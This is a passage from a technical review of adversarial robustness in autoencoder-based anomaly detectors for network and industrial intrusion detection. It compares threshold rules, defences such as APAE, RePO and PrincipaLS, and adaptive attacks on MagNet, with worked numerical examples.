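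*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) treats each known kind of attack in turn as unknown, finds the threshold that gives the best F1 score for that attack, and averages the thresholds. Each threshold is therefore based on an attack that the models in use have not learned, which is closer to the real task of detecting unknown attacks. A new attack may still be harder to detect than any of the known ones.

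### A worked example

Suppose the reconstruction errors of normal inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Known attacks have errors with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. To make false alarms and misses equally likely, the defender places τ the same number of standard deviations from each mean:

(τ − 1) / 0.2 = (3 − τ) / 0.5

This gives τ ≈ 1.57, about 2.86 standard deviations from the mean errors of both normal inputs and known attacks. Only 0.2% of normal inputs lie above the threshold, and the same share of known attacks lies below it.

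Then a new attack appears, with a mean error of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The detector catches about 54% of it. A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal errors, about 1.47, catches 67%. Other ways of setting the threshold give these results:

| Rule | τ | False alarms | Known attacks caught | New attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates on known attacks | 1.57 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 54% |
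| Best F1, half the validation data attacks | 1.62 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 48% |
| Best F1, 1% of the validation data attacks | 1.82 | 0.002% | 99.1% | 24% |
| 95th percentile of normal errors | 1.33 | 5% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99th percentile | 1.47 | 1% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 99.5th percentile | 1.52 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.62 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 48% |

A threshold set at the 99th percentile of normal data detects more of the new attack than one that balances the errors on known attacks, but only because it allows almost five times as many false alarms. Normal data contain no information about the new attack. At the 99.9th percentile, the threshold set on normal data does worse than the balanced one.

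Any threshold corresponds to a percentile of the errors on normal inputs, and 1.57 is roughly the 99.8th. If the defender calibrates only on benign inputs, they choose the percentile by how many false alarms they can handle. If they also have labelled attacks, they raise the threshold into the gap between the normal errors and the errors on those attacks, which removes false alarms and loses hardly any detections. A subtler attack can then go undetected because its error falls in that gap, below the threshold.

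Error-maximising training can make this worse. If it raises the mean error of the known attacks from 3 to 6 and changes nothing else, the balanced threshold rises to 2.43 and the detector catches only 0.3% of the new attack. If the threshold had been a percentile of normal errors, detection of the new attack would have stayed at 67%. A defender who trains on known bad samples therefore has a particular reason not to tune the threshold on them too.

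Samples of both attacks would help set the threshold. Balancing the errors separately for each attack gives thresholds of 1.57 and 1.24. Their average, about 1.41, catches 74% of the subtler attack with 2% false alarms.

Drift affects every rule in the table. If the mean normal error rose from 1 to 1.2, the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 9% at the 99th-percentile threshold and from 0.2% to about 3% at the balanced threshold.

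None of these thresholds stops an attacker who can control the error. An altered attack with an error of 1.3 gets past all of them. A lower threshold only makes the attacker change the input more. In the toy model with k2 at 0, an anomaly's error equals its distance from the normal data, so an attacker must move an anomaly with an error of 3 by 1.43 to get under a threshold of 1.57, and by 1.53 to get under 1.47. If the attacker can bring the error down to 1, the average for normal inputs, the defender would have to flag half the normal inputs to catch the attack.

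### The remaining settings

A detector trained on normal data, with a threshold set on benign data, still has other settings, such as the size of the latent code, the number of training passes and the averaging window. Researchers often choose these by how well the detector catches attacks. Erba and colleagues averaged the error over 45 minutes on BATADAL and 60 seconds on WADI because those windows separated attacks from false alarms reasonably well. Munawar and colleagues also used the AUROC to balance their training.

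*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, criticises MagNet for having many such settings, including autoencoder designs that had to differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10. A defender who has labelled attacks can use them to tune these settings, the review notes, but otherwise has to guess.

Wolsing and colleagues measured how much that guess matters by running four industrial detectors that train only on normal data, each with up to 10,000 random combinations of settings, on three datasets. MinMax, which raises an alarm when a sensor leaves its normal range, needed little tuning. On SWaT, a water treatment testbed, its median F1 score was 0.80 and its best was 0.82. TABOR, which combines range checks with models of how sensor readings change over time, had a median of 0.15 and a best of 0.79. A paper that reported only TABOR's best score would mislead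 an operator who has no attacks to tune on.

Settings chosen for one plant did not transfer well to another. Wolsing and colleagues took each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one dataset and tried them on the other two. The typical F1 score was 0.18 below the best achievable on the new dataset, and on average the copied settings did no better than random ones.

None of these four detectors is a plain autoencoder, though one is a neural network that predicts upcoming sensor readings. Fung and colleagues had earlier found that reconstruction-based detectors performed well over a wide range of settings, but Wolsing and colleagues point out that this range came from attack samples.

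### Two detectors built around a known attack

Bunzel and Siwakoti designed two detectors to catch PANDA, the attack that converts packets into an image and alters only the columns for the time between packets. Each detector supplements the ordinary autoencoder, and traffic passes only if both the detector and the autoencoder accept it. The attacker doesn't know about the extra detectors.

The traffic came from real household devices, including cameras, smart TVs and speakers. The attacks were port scanning, service detection (finding out which programs a device runs) and ARP spoofing (impersonating another device on the local network).

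The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) examines where in the image the autoencoder's error falls. It adds up the absolute errors in the 32 timing columns and divides them by the total over all 235 columns:

S = error in the timing columns / error in all columns

If S is 0.160 or more, RLD flags the window of 235 packets as adversarial. An error spread evenly over the image would give 32/235, or about 0.136, so the threshold is only slightly higher. On camera traffic, S averaged about 0.037 for clean windows and 0.32 for altered ones. For ARP spoofing, the averages were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.19. Bunzel and Siwakoti don't explain how they chose 0.160. If they chose it by comparing clean and altered windows, the threshold depends on the attack as much as the features do.

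The Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency detector (FPC) uses timing data instead of the image. It has its own small autoencoder, trained on clean timing data with 32 bits for each of 235 packets. Its error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to a bit's correct value. A network that output 0.5 for every bit would have an error of 0.69. The threshold is 0.36, the 99th percentile of the errors on clean traffic.

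| | RLD | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.160 | 0.36 |
| Clean windows | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Clean windows flagged | 2 | 1 |
| Altered windows | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Altered windows missed | 111 | 19 |
| Detection rate | 99.7% | 98.6% |

FPC needs no attack data for its training or its threshold, but Bunzel and Siwakoti state that both detectors use timing features because PANDA is known to change timing. Calibrating the threshold on benign data limits how often unusual timing raises a false alarm, but no threshold on timing bits can reveal a change to packet lengths or port numbers.

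A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 13 of 1,342 clean windows, but FPC flagged one, so the clean test windows were apparently easier to reconstruct than the ones used to set the threshold. The paper calls these test windows benign, but some may be attack traffic that had not yet been altered, since there is exactly one for every altered window and ARP spoofing has its own clean score. If so, the few false alarms would not show how often the detectors flag harmless traffic.

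RLD failed on one device, a Lenovo smart bulb, where it caught 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service-detection traffic. This barely affects the overall detection rate because the bulb contributed so few windows. The whole test had only 111 misses, so those two cases can account for at most about 154 of the 39,058 altered windows. Bunzel and Siwakoti suggest that RLD may struggle when the reconstruction of altered traffic resembles that of benign traffic, which is the goal of an evasion attack.

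The RLD results also come from altered images that nobody had turned back into traffic. The attack could change each timing value by up to 0.5. If those values start out as bits, many end up at 0.5, which no real packet can produce. A simple check for values other than 0 and 1 would also catch them. The FPC test was more realistic because it used traffic saved as packet files and read back. But saving the traffic undid most of the disguise, so the original autoencoder would probably have flagged much of it anyway.

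Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that they tested only FGSM attacks from the PANDA family. They set their thresholds on a single dataset and expect other networks to need new ones. They also warn that an attacker could evade both detectors by altering other packet fields while keeping the timing close to normal, or by optimising against the detectors directly.

To cover more fields, they suggest training a separate autoencoder for each group of features, such as port numbers or packet lengths. A defender could calibrate each one on clean traffic, but ten detectors, each set at the 99th percentile, could together flag as many as 10% of normal windows.

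## Defences that use no attack samples, and what they still assume

A defender can train the detector without attack samples and instead change how it reconstructs or scores its inputs. Some of these methods come with a proof that bounds what any attacker can achieve. All of them still depend on assumptions, such as how far an attacker can alter an input or how clean the training data are.

### Scoring by the nearest possible output

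In the toy model, lowering k2 to −9 gave an anomaly an error of 30, but the attacker could hide the anomaly by moving it only 2.9 units, because the error fell by ten for every unit moved. Goodge and colleagues built the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE) around a score that can't fall by more than the distance the input moves.

Let M be the set of all outputs the decoder can produce, and let f(x) be the point in M closest to x, called the projection of x onto M. The score is the distance to that point:

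err(x) = ||x − f(x)||

Now suppose an attacker moves x to y, a distance of ε. Then

err(x) = ||x − f(x)|| ≤ ||x − f(y)|| ≤ ||x − y|| + ||y − f(y)|| = ε + err(y)

The first inequality holds because f(y) is also in M, and no point in M is closer to x than f(x). The second is the triangle inequality applied to x, y and f(y). The error after the move is therefore at least err(x) − ε, and swapping x and y shows that it is at most err(x) + ε.

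An anomaly with an error of 3 must therefore move by at least 2 to reach a threshold of 1. The toy model gave the same distance when k2 was 0, because the decoder then returned the nearest point it could produce.

The proof depends only on how far the attack moves the input, so it covers attacks that nobody has seen. But the defender has to measure that distance in the same norm as the error. One of the datasets in the APAE experiments has 1,220 features. An attacker who changes each of them by only 0.1 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.1 · √1220, or about 3.5, which is far enough that the proof doesn't rule out a successful attack.

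The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an anomaly's error is large. With k2 and k3 at 0.8, the toy decoder can produce every point in the space, so the nearest point it can produce to any anomaly is the anomaly itself, and the error is 0. Error-maximising training doesn't fix this. With k2 at −0.5, the decoder can still produce (0, 3, 0) from a different latent code, and an exact projection would find that code and undo the training's effect on the error.

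### Why the approximation loses the guarantee

For a real network, M is too complicated for anyone to find the nearest point exactly. Goodge and colleagues start from the latent code z that the encoder gives for x, then improve it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed:

z ← z − α · ∇||x − D(z)||²

Here α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. Each step changes the code so that the decoder's output moves closer to x. The final score is the distance between x and the last output.

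This search can stop at a code that no small change improves, even though a much better code exists elsewhere. Suppose an anomaly lies 1.2 from the nearest point in M, but the search stops at an output 3 away, giving a score of 3. If the attacker moves the anomaly 0.2 closer to M, the search might take a different path and find the nearest point, now 1 away, which would lower the score by 2. The defender can't tell which anomalies have this weakness without knowing their true nearest points.

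The search lowers reconstruction errors, unlike error-maximising training, which raises them on bad samples. At a fixed threshold, lower errors can only help someone trying to evade detection. If a plain autoencoder reconstructs an altered anomaly well enough for it to pass, the search will reconstruct it at least as well, provided that no step increases the error.

The search can make evasion harder only by lowering the threshold. Suppose it cuts the 99th percentile of normal errors from 1 to 0.3, and cuts an anomaly's error from 3 to 2.5, which is its true distance from M. With the new threshold, the attacker must move the anomaly by at least 2.2. With the plain autoencoder and the old threshold, a move of 1.5 might have been enough. If the search had reduced the anomaly's error more than the normal errors, the defence would have made evasion easier.

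The search should also reduce false alarms, because when a tiny change has shifted a normal input's latent code, adjusting that code can repair the reconstruction.

However, APAE cut the number of images processed per second from about 18,000 to 4,000 when *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* measured the speed of several defences on small photographs.

### APAE's feature weighting and results

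APAE's other component concerns features that the autoencoder always reconstructs badly, whether or not anything is wrong. It divides each feature's error J by that feature's median error, plus a small constant c:

weighted error = J / (c + median of J)

Suppose the typical error is 0.1 for a turbulent flow reading and 0.001 for a tank level reading, and during an attack the errors are 0.12 and 0.02. The flow contributes more to a plain sum even though its error is almost normal. With c at 0.0001, the weighted errors are about 1.2 for the flow and 18 for the tank level, so the tank level contributes most of the weighted sum.

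Weighting the errors changes what the theorem would guarantee, even for an exact projection. In this example, moving the tank reading by 0.01 can change its weighted error by about 9. The one-for-one limit would still hold only if the defender used the same weights both to measure the attacker's moves and to find the nearest point.

Goodge and colleagues tested APAE on two water-plant testbeds, WADI and SWaT. They trained on about 1.05 million samples from WADI and 497,000 from SWaT. Anomalies made up 6% of the WADI test data and 12% of the SWaT test data. They used two attacks: one added random changes and kept those that lowered the reconstruction error, and the other followed the gradient.

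The plain autoencoder was vulnerable, especially to the gradient attack. Goodge and colleagues say the weighting mainly improves detection and doesn't necessarily improve robustness by itself. They report that combining it with the latent search makes the detector more accurate and more robust, with or without an attack. The tests altered only anomalies, so they cover evasion but not attacks that cause false alarms.

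APAE trains without attack samples, but like a plain autoencoder it needs normal data free of anomalies. Its constant c also needs tuning. The best value ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001 depending on the dataset, and a defender without labelled attacks has no direct way to find it.

An attacker has to differentiate through every step of the search to get the gradient of the full defence. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) used an attack designed for such cases and found both APAE and PrincipaLS, a later defence, far less robust than its own detector.

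### Hiding features and scoring the guesses

An autoencoder with spare capacity can copy an anomaly from input to output. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make copying impossible for most of the input. Their method, Reconstruction from Partial Observation (RePO), sets a random 75% of the features to zero on average and trains the network to reproduce the complete original. With r as a list of random zeros and ones, the loss on a normal input is

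||F(x ⊙ r) − x||²

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own zero or one, and F is the whole network. At test time, the detector hides features in the same way and scores the input by the mean squared error over all features, including the hidden ones.

Traffic gets a low score only if its features can be predicted from whichever quarter of them is visible. An attacker therefore has to keep the altered features consistent with the rest. Most replays of old readings in the water networks failed because they did not meet the same requirement.

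A random mask can also hide the features that matter most for a normal input and cause a false alarm. An extended version, RePO+, uses one trained network to score each input under 100 masks. It splits the scores into five groups of 20 and adds up the lowest score from each group.

Hashemi and Keller argue that masking will often hide an attacker's changes if only a few features are changed. Taking the lowest scores weakens this argument, because an attack that works through a single feature needs only one mask in each group to reveal that feature. The chance that this happens in all five groups is about 98%. The protection is much better against attacks that need several features to be visible together. With three, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

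The detector examines 20 consecutive packets between the same two addresses. Each packet has 29 features, such as its length, port numbers and the delay since the previous packet, so each input has 580 features. Hashemi and Keller also built a version that works on summaries of whole connections, called flows. They trained both versions on a public dataset's traffic from one Monday, which included more than 11 million harmless packets, and tested them on traffic from the following four days.

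They compared the packet version with Kitsune, which uses either a group of autoencoders or a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model made of several bell curves. The flow version's strongest competitor was based on a BiGAN, a pair of networks that learn to generate data and to recognise generated data. The table gives the average detection rate over 11 kinds of attack:

| Traffic | False alarm rate | RePO+ | Competitor |
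|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, unaltered | 1% | 34.8% | 5.7% (Kitsune, autoencoders) |
| Packets, adversarial | 10% | 62.1% | 16.6% (Kitsune, Gaussian mixture) |
| Flows, unaltered | 1% | 25.5% | 15.1% (BiGAN) |
| Flows, adversarial | 10% | 47.0% | 35.7% (BiGAN) |

The rise from 34.8% to 62.1% comes from a higher false-alarm rate, not from the attack making packets easier to detect. Hashemi and Keller allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 1% in the adversarial tests because the competing detectors caught too little at 1% for a test of evasion to be useful. At 10%, the packet attack lowered RePO+'s detection rate by 2.4 percentage points and Kitsune's by 26.7.

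A false alarm rate of 10% would be unworkable on most networks. The four test days contained about 44 million packets, roughly nine-tenths of them harmless, so the detector would have flagged about four million harmless packets. The evidence for robustness comes from tests at this 10% rate, while the results at 1% are for undisguised traffic.

The attack was more realistic than changing numbers in a feature list. The attacker could delay packets, split them, or inject fake ones that the victim's computer would ignore but the detector would read. The fake packets could contain almost any valid values. For the packet version, Hashemi and Keller used only the first 25,000 packets of each attack because crafting took so long.

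The attacker had a complete copy of the detector but could not query the one in use, which draws different masks. A packet that barely passes on the attacker's copy may therefore fail on the real detector. The attacker can allow for this by keeping a change only if the packet passes comfortably with many newly drawn masks. The randomness makes the attack harder but keeps nothing secret, because the attacker can draw masks from the same distribution.

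RePO sets no perturbation budget and needs no attack samples, but it needs a period of traffic known to be harmless. Its choice of features also limits what it can detect. Hashemi and Keller left out web attacks because the evidence is in the packets' contents, which the detector doesn't use. Botnet traffic was hard to detect because its pattern appears across many sources, and the detector looks at only one pair of addresses at a time.

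### Restricting the latent code

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel propose Principal Latent Space (PrincipaLS), which discards most of the latent code, whereas RePO hides most of the input. PrincipaLS does this by forcing the code through a few patterns learned from normal data. A detector with one normal class can lose this much detail because it only has to rebuild that class, while a classifier has to keep enough to tell many classes apart.

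For a 32-by-32 image, the encoder in their experiments produces a 4-by-4 grid with hundreds of numbers at each position. That is several thousand numbers for a handwritten digit of 1,024 pixels, so the undefended network has no real bottleneck. PrincipaLS applies principal component analysis to the grid twice:

1. At each position, it keeps only the component along one learned direction. Each position now has a single number, so 16 remain.
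2. It describes those 16 numbers as a mixture of eight learned maps, which leaves eight numbers.
3. It reverses both steps to restore a code of the original size, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that.

During training, the network keeps the directions and maps as running averages and updates them a little with each batch. They stay fixed at test time, so an attacker can change the eight numbers but not the patterns they multiply. When the normal digit was a 2, the decoder turned every digit into a 2, so other digits had large reconstruction errors. In the toy model, this corresponds to setting k2 and k3 to 0.

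Lo, Oza and Patel combined PrincipaLS with adversarial training on altered normal images to defend against attackers with full knowledge of the network. This version needs no recorded attacks, but it assumes an attack method and a limit on the size of the change. On MNIST, that limit was about 0.1 per pixel in both training and testing.

The table shows the AUROC in per cent under projected gradient descent, when the attacker alters both normal images and anomalies or only the anomalies.

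| Dataset | Images altered | No defence | Adversarial training | With PrincipaLS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Both kinds | 5.1 | 35.7 | 70.6 |
| MNIST | Anomalies only | 93.9 | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both kinds | 8.8 | 36.8 | 61.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Anomalies only | 78.8 | 67.7 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both kinds | 3.4 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anomalies only | 33.2 | 32.8 | 40.7 |

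PrincipaLS did better than adversarial training in every row. But an intruder usually can't alter other people's normal traffic, so the rows where only anomalies are attacked are closer to an evasion attack. In those rows, the defended network did worse than the undefended one on MNIST, about the same on Fashion-MNIST and better on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain against the combined attack came from limiting the errors on normal images.

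The CIFAR-10 scores are all worse than guessing, even with PrincipaLS. So are the scores on two more realistic datasets, photographs of manufactured parts and surveillance video, when the attacker alters both kinds of image. On these, the scores were 24.3% and 22.3% with PrincipaLS, compared with 3.2% and 3.4% without a defence.

Lo, Oza and Patel also tested a version of PrincipaLS trained only on clean images. With no attack, it raised the AUROC from 96.4% to 97.3% on MNIST and from 89.2% to 92.2% on Fashion-MNIST. They then tested it against attacks computed on a different network, as an attacker with only a substitute model would have to do. It scored 90.7% on MNIST and 74.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79.0% and 56.2% for the undefended autoencoder. Adding adversarial training lowered PrincipaLS's scores against these attacks to 86.6% and 71.1%.

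An attack also informed the choice of how many maps to keep. Keeping one instead of eight lowered the MNIST score under attack from 70.6% to 54.9%, because it discarded too much of the normal digit. Keeping 12 lowered it to 66.7% but didn't change the score on clean images, so a defender tuning on clean images alone would have had no reason to prefer eight maps to 12.

PrincipaLS also depends on the normal data being fairly uniform. When both 0 and 2 were treated as normal digits, its score under attack was 41.2%, still far better than the 5.1% for no defence and 5.2% for adversarial training alone.

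### A bound on a smoother score

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* offers another proof about how fast the score can change. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction and speed at which points should move to turn one distribution into another. This detector simplifies the idea by sending all normal data to a single point, the origin. For a normal input x, the network v learns to output −x, the step that would take x there. The score is how far that step misses:

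S(x) = ||v(x) + x||

The network also takes a time between 0 and 1 as input, but its target is the same at every time and the choice of time hardly affects the results. During testing, the time is fixed at 1, so one pass through the network gives the score.

The proof assumes that v has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance ε never moves the output by more than L · ε. The score then changes by at most (L + 1) · ε, because the output contributes up to L · ε and the x in the formula contributes the other ε.

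To lower an anomaly's score from 3 to 1, an attacker must move the input by at least 2/(L + 1). If the detector works well, L can't be much below 1, because the outputs for two normal inputs must be about as far apart as the inputs themselves. The guaranteed minimum move is therefore at most about 1, half of what an exact projection would give. If the network has three layers and each can stretch distances by a factor of 5, the best bound from those factors is L = 125, which reduces the guaranteed minimum move to 0.016.

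Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, so the same argument applies to a plain autoencoder. −v(x) serves as a reconstruction in the formula for S(x), although the paper distinguishes the two and reports a comparison to support the distinction. The guarantee is useful only if someone measures L or keeps it small. The paper suggests keeping it small with gradient penalties or with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

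A small L doesn't guarantee good detection. A network that output −x for every input x would have L = 1 and a score of zero everywhere, so it would be perfectly stable but would never flag an input.

The main experiments measure accuracy, speed and explanation quality on unattacked data. Across 47 tabular datasets, the detector had the best average AUROC rank of 45 methods, at 5.7. On the largest dataset, with about 299,000 samples and 500 features, scoring took 1.5 seconds, compared with over 13 hours for the runner-up by AUROC. Accuracy fell when the researchers added anomalies to the training data, so this method also needs clean training data. The bound assumes Euclidean distance after rescaling each feature by its spread in the training set. A change that is small in physical units can therefore be large by this measure if the feature normally varies very little.

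### Looking for a change in entropy

None of these bounds helps if the attacker's input already reconstructs like normal data. *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues, 2025) looks for such attacks in the latent code. The method applies an invertible transformation, which loses no information, and measures the change in differential entropy, which describes how spread out a continuous distribution is.

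If g is the transformation and Z is the latent code, a standard result gives

entropy of g(Z) = entropy of Z + average of log|det J(Z)|

The last term is the average logarithm of the factor by which g stretches volume around each code. Doubling both numbers in a two-number code multiplies every area by 4, so it adds log 4, about 1.39, for any data. Such uniform stretching can't separate attacks from normal traffic. For the term to help, g has to stretch some regions more than others, and the attacks have to fall in regions where the stretching differs from what is usual for normal codes.

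Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues report better results than existing defences on KDD'99 and X-IIoTID, a dataset of traffic from industrial devices. They describe the method as semi-supervised, which can mean training on normal data alone, as in the flow-matching paper, or training that also includes some labelled anomalies, as in Deep SAD.

The method assumes that attacks change the entropy in an unusual way, instead of assuming that the autoencoder reconstructs adversarial inputs badly. An attacker who knew the transformation could try to match both the entropy change and the reconstruction error of normal inputs.

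### A detector between the layers

D'Angelo and colleagues designed their inter-layer autoencoder to work alongside an existing neural classifier or anomaly detector without retraining it. They say the autoencoder needs no prior knowledge of the specific attack and works against a broad range of attacks.

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data Through Nonuniform Impact* describes a related defence, which trains a small model to predict a classifier's deeper features from its early ones and uses the prediction error to detect adversarial inputs. Suppose a deep feature is normally twice an early one, and an attack moves the early feature from 1 to 1.1 and the deep one from 2 to −3. The model predicts 2.2 for the deep feature, so its error is 5.2, even though the early feature barely changed. The defence needs no examples of the attack, but it assumes that the attack disturbs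 some layers more than others.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested their claim on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of laboratory network traffic. They trained a target model on it, then created adversarial samples from the same data under rules meant to keep the malicious traffic working. The defence detected all of them, but a 100% detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The result is also specific to the threat model and constraints they chose.

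Keeping the traffic functional makes the test more realistic, but it also limits the attack to changes the researchers thought of. Hashemi and Keller's attacker could inject packets that the victim ignored, which keeps an attack working without altering its original packets. Perfect detection on one dataset supports the claim that the defence can be built without attack samples, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence will catch attacks made under other rules or on other networks.

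## Tests against unfamiliar attacks and attackers who know the defence

A defence may do well in tests only because the attacks resemble those its designers had in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a defence should also withstand future attacks that stay within the limits the defender has stated. Testing this requires an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is final, using everything known about it.

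A fair test of an autoencoder would use attacks that were not used to train it or set its threshold. These attacks would also search for longer than those in training, try other norms and features, and optimise against the whole defence. The two detectors that Bunzel and Siwakoti built around packet timing haven't been tested this way, because their attacker didn't know the detectors existed.

### What can go wrong in a test

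Suppose one attack hides half the anomalies and a second attack hides the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends judging a defence on each input by the attack that works best on that input.

Even researchers who try adaptive attacks often miss the ones that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

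If a defence changes, it has to be tested again with an attack designed for the new version. *DEFUSE* (2026) looks for images that carry a hidden trigger by comparing each image with its reconstruction. An adaptive attack that made the two more alike lowered the AUROC to 78%. Adding random noise to the attacked images brought it back to 90%, but the attack wasn't designed to account for the noise, so the 90% doesn't come from an adaptive test.

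Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, limited the attacker with an autoencoder's alarm instead of a norm. The attacker could change electricity readings by any amount that didn't set off the alarm, and aimed to spoil a forecast made from those readings. Even after the forecaster had trained on such attacks, its average error under attack was nearly five times as large as on clean data.

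Their experiments also show that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. On data about US births, with an alarm based on forecast error, PGD raised the average error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while an attack that used no gradients raised it to 922.4.

### MagNet against better attackers

Meng and Chen knew that MagNet was vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge of it. In their test, every adversarial image computed against the autoencoder fooled the system. They then trained several autoencoders and picked one at random at run time, which raised accuracy on these images from 0% to 80%.

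Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got around MagNet's randomness without knowing the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for images that fooled all of them. These images fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

MagNet made the attacker change the images more, raising the average L2 change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. This is a modest gain for a defence that had stopped nearly every attack in its original MNIST tests.

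The same study broke APE-GAN, which is trained on FGSM samples to remove the perturbation before classification. All the attacks succeeded, and the network's output images were on average further from the originals than the adversarial images were. MagNet, which used no attack samples, also failed against an attack aimed at it.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, beat MagNet with an attacker who didn't know it was in use. Their attack also penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, which concentrates the change on the pixels that matter most. About 90% of the adversarial images evaded MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10. The L2 attack that MagNet was known to resist succeeded at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10.

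The successful images also had larger L2 distortions, about 2.8 on MNIST compared with 1.5 for the L2 attack. The larger distortion alone doesn't explain the result, because strengthening the L2 attack never got many more images past MagNet on MNIST. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of the defence and couldn't reproduce its original results, so their version may have been weaker.

### The water-network experiment

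Flatscher and colleagues tested whether training could make an autoencoder harder to evade. Their test set from the simulated water network had 2,089 samples, of which 407 were attacks. They trained the same network with three losses:

- the ordinary squared reconstruction error
- an adversarial loss like ARAE's, with the clean original as the target
- a "sensitivity" loss, which adds a penalty when tiny random noise moves the latent code and is much cheaper to compute

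The attacker knew each model completely. For each sample, the attacker could change all 51 features or only the 37, 25, 13 or one with the most influence at the start of the attack. The table gives the average change needed to evade detection, divided by the number of features the attacker could alter, and the percentage of attack samples that the attacker failed to hide.

| Features open | Change needed: ordinary | Adversarial | Sensitivity | Failed attacks: ordinary | Adversarial | Sensitivity |
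|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.0123 | 0.0215 | 0.0087 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| 37 | 0.0114 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 | 24.7 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
| 25 | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
| 13 | 0.0018 | 0.0210 | 0.0022 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 39.1 |
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

When the attacker could change all 51 features, adversarial training raised the average change needed for a successful attack by about 75%, but more attacks succeeded. When the attacker could change 37 features, it made the detector worse on both measures. It improved both only when the attacker could change 13.

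The two measures can disagree because the average leaves out failed attacks. Suppose there are four attack samples. Three can be hidden from the first model with a change of 0.1, and the fourth can't be hidden. The average is 0.1 and 25% of attacks fail. Against the second model, the same three still need a change of 0.1, but the fourth can now be hidden with a change of 0.9. The average triples to 0.3 and no attacks fail. Judged by the average, the second model looks much more robust, although no sample became harder to hide and one became easier.

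Flatscher and colleagues suggest that they could disguise some attacks from the adversarially trained model that they couldn't disguise from the other models.

The failure rates are hard to interpret too. When the attacker can change every feature by any amount, no attack should fail, because the attacker could replace all 51 readings with normal ones. Yet 22.7% of attacks failed against the ordinary model, so the gradient search must have stopped before it found an input that would pass. The rate fell to 18.3% with adversarial training, which may partly be because the training made the error easier for the search to follow.

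Another part of that fall probably comes from a difference in the models' ordinary detection rates rather than from the attack. The bottom row roughly shows these rates, because the one-feature attack needed almost no change. The adversarially trained model's rate is 2.7 percentage points lower, which would account for more than half of the 4.4-point difference with 51 features.

These comparisons reflect each model's threshold as well as its training loss. Each model used the threshold that gave its best F1 score. Those scores were 0.668 for ordinary training, 0.678 for adversarial training and 0.656 for sensitivity training, and the researchers attributed the differences to chance. But the sensitivity-trained model ended up with a lower threshold than the others.

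Flatscher and colleagues argue that the tests with few features matter most, since a real intruder rarely controls the whole plant. In the two such tests, with 13 features and with one, each new loss beat ordinary training once and lost to it once, so the failure rates don't support their claim that both losses clearly did better there. The sensitivity loss won by only 0.4 percentage points, or about two samples. All 407 samples also come from only seven simulated attacks, so neighbouring samples probably succeed or fail together. Their more cautious conclusion, that neither method clearly helped in every test, fits the table better.

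### Attacking normal and anomalous images together

Two January 2025 papers by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, *Killing It with Zero-Shot* and *RODEO*, test a range of image detectors against PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning. The detectors include APAE, which searches for the closest reconstruction it can find, and PrincipaLS, which restricts the latent code. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* also introduces a detector called ZARND, and *RODEO* introduces one called RODEO.

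The attacks raise the scores of normal images and lower the scores of anomalies, to cover both attackers who want false alarms and attackers who want to avoid detection. This is a much harder test than altering only the anomalies. Suppose every normal image scores 1, every anomaly scores 3, and an attack can shift any score by 1.5. If the attacker alters only the anomalies, they drop to 1.5, which is still above every normal image, and the AUROC stays at 100%. If the attacker alters both, the normal images also rise to 2.5, above every anomaly, and the AUROC falls to 0%.

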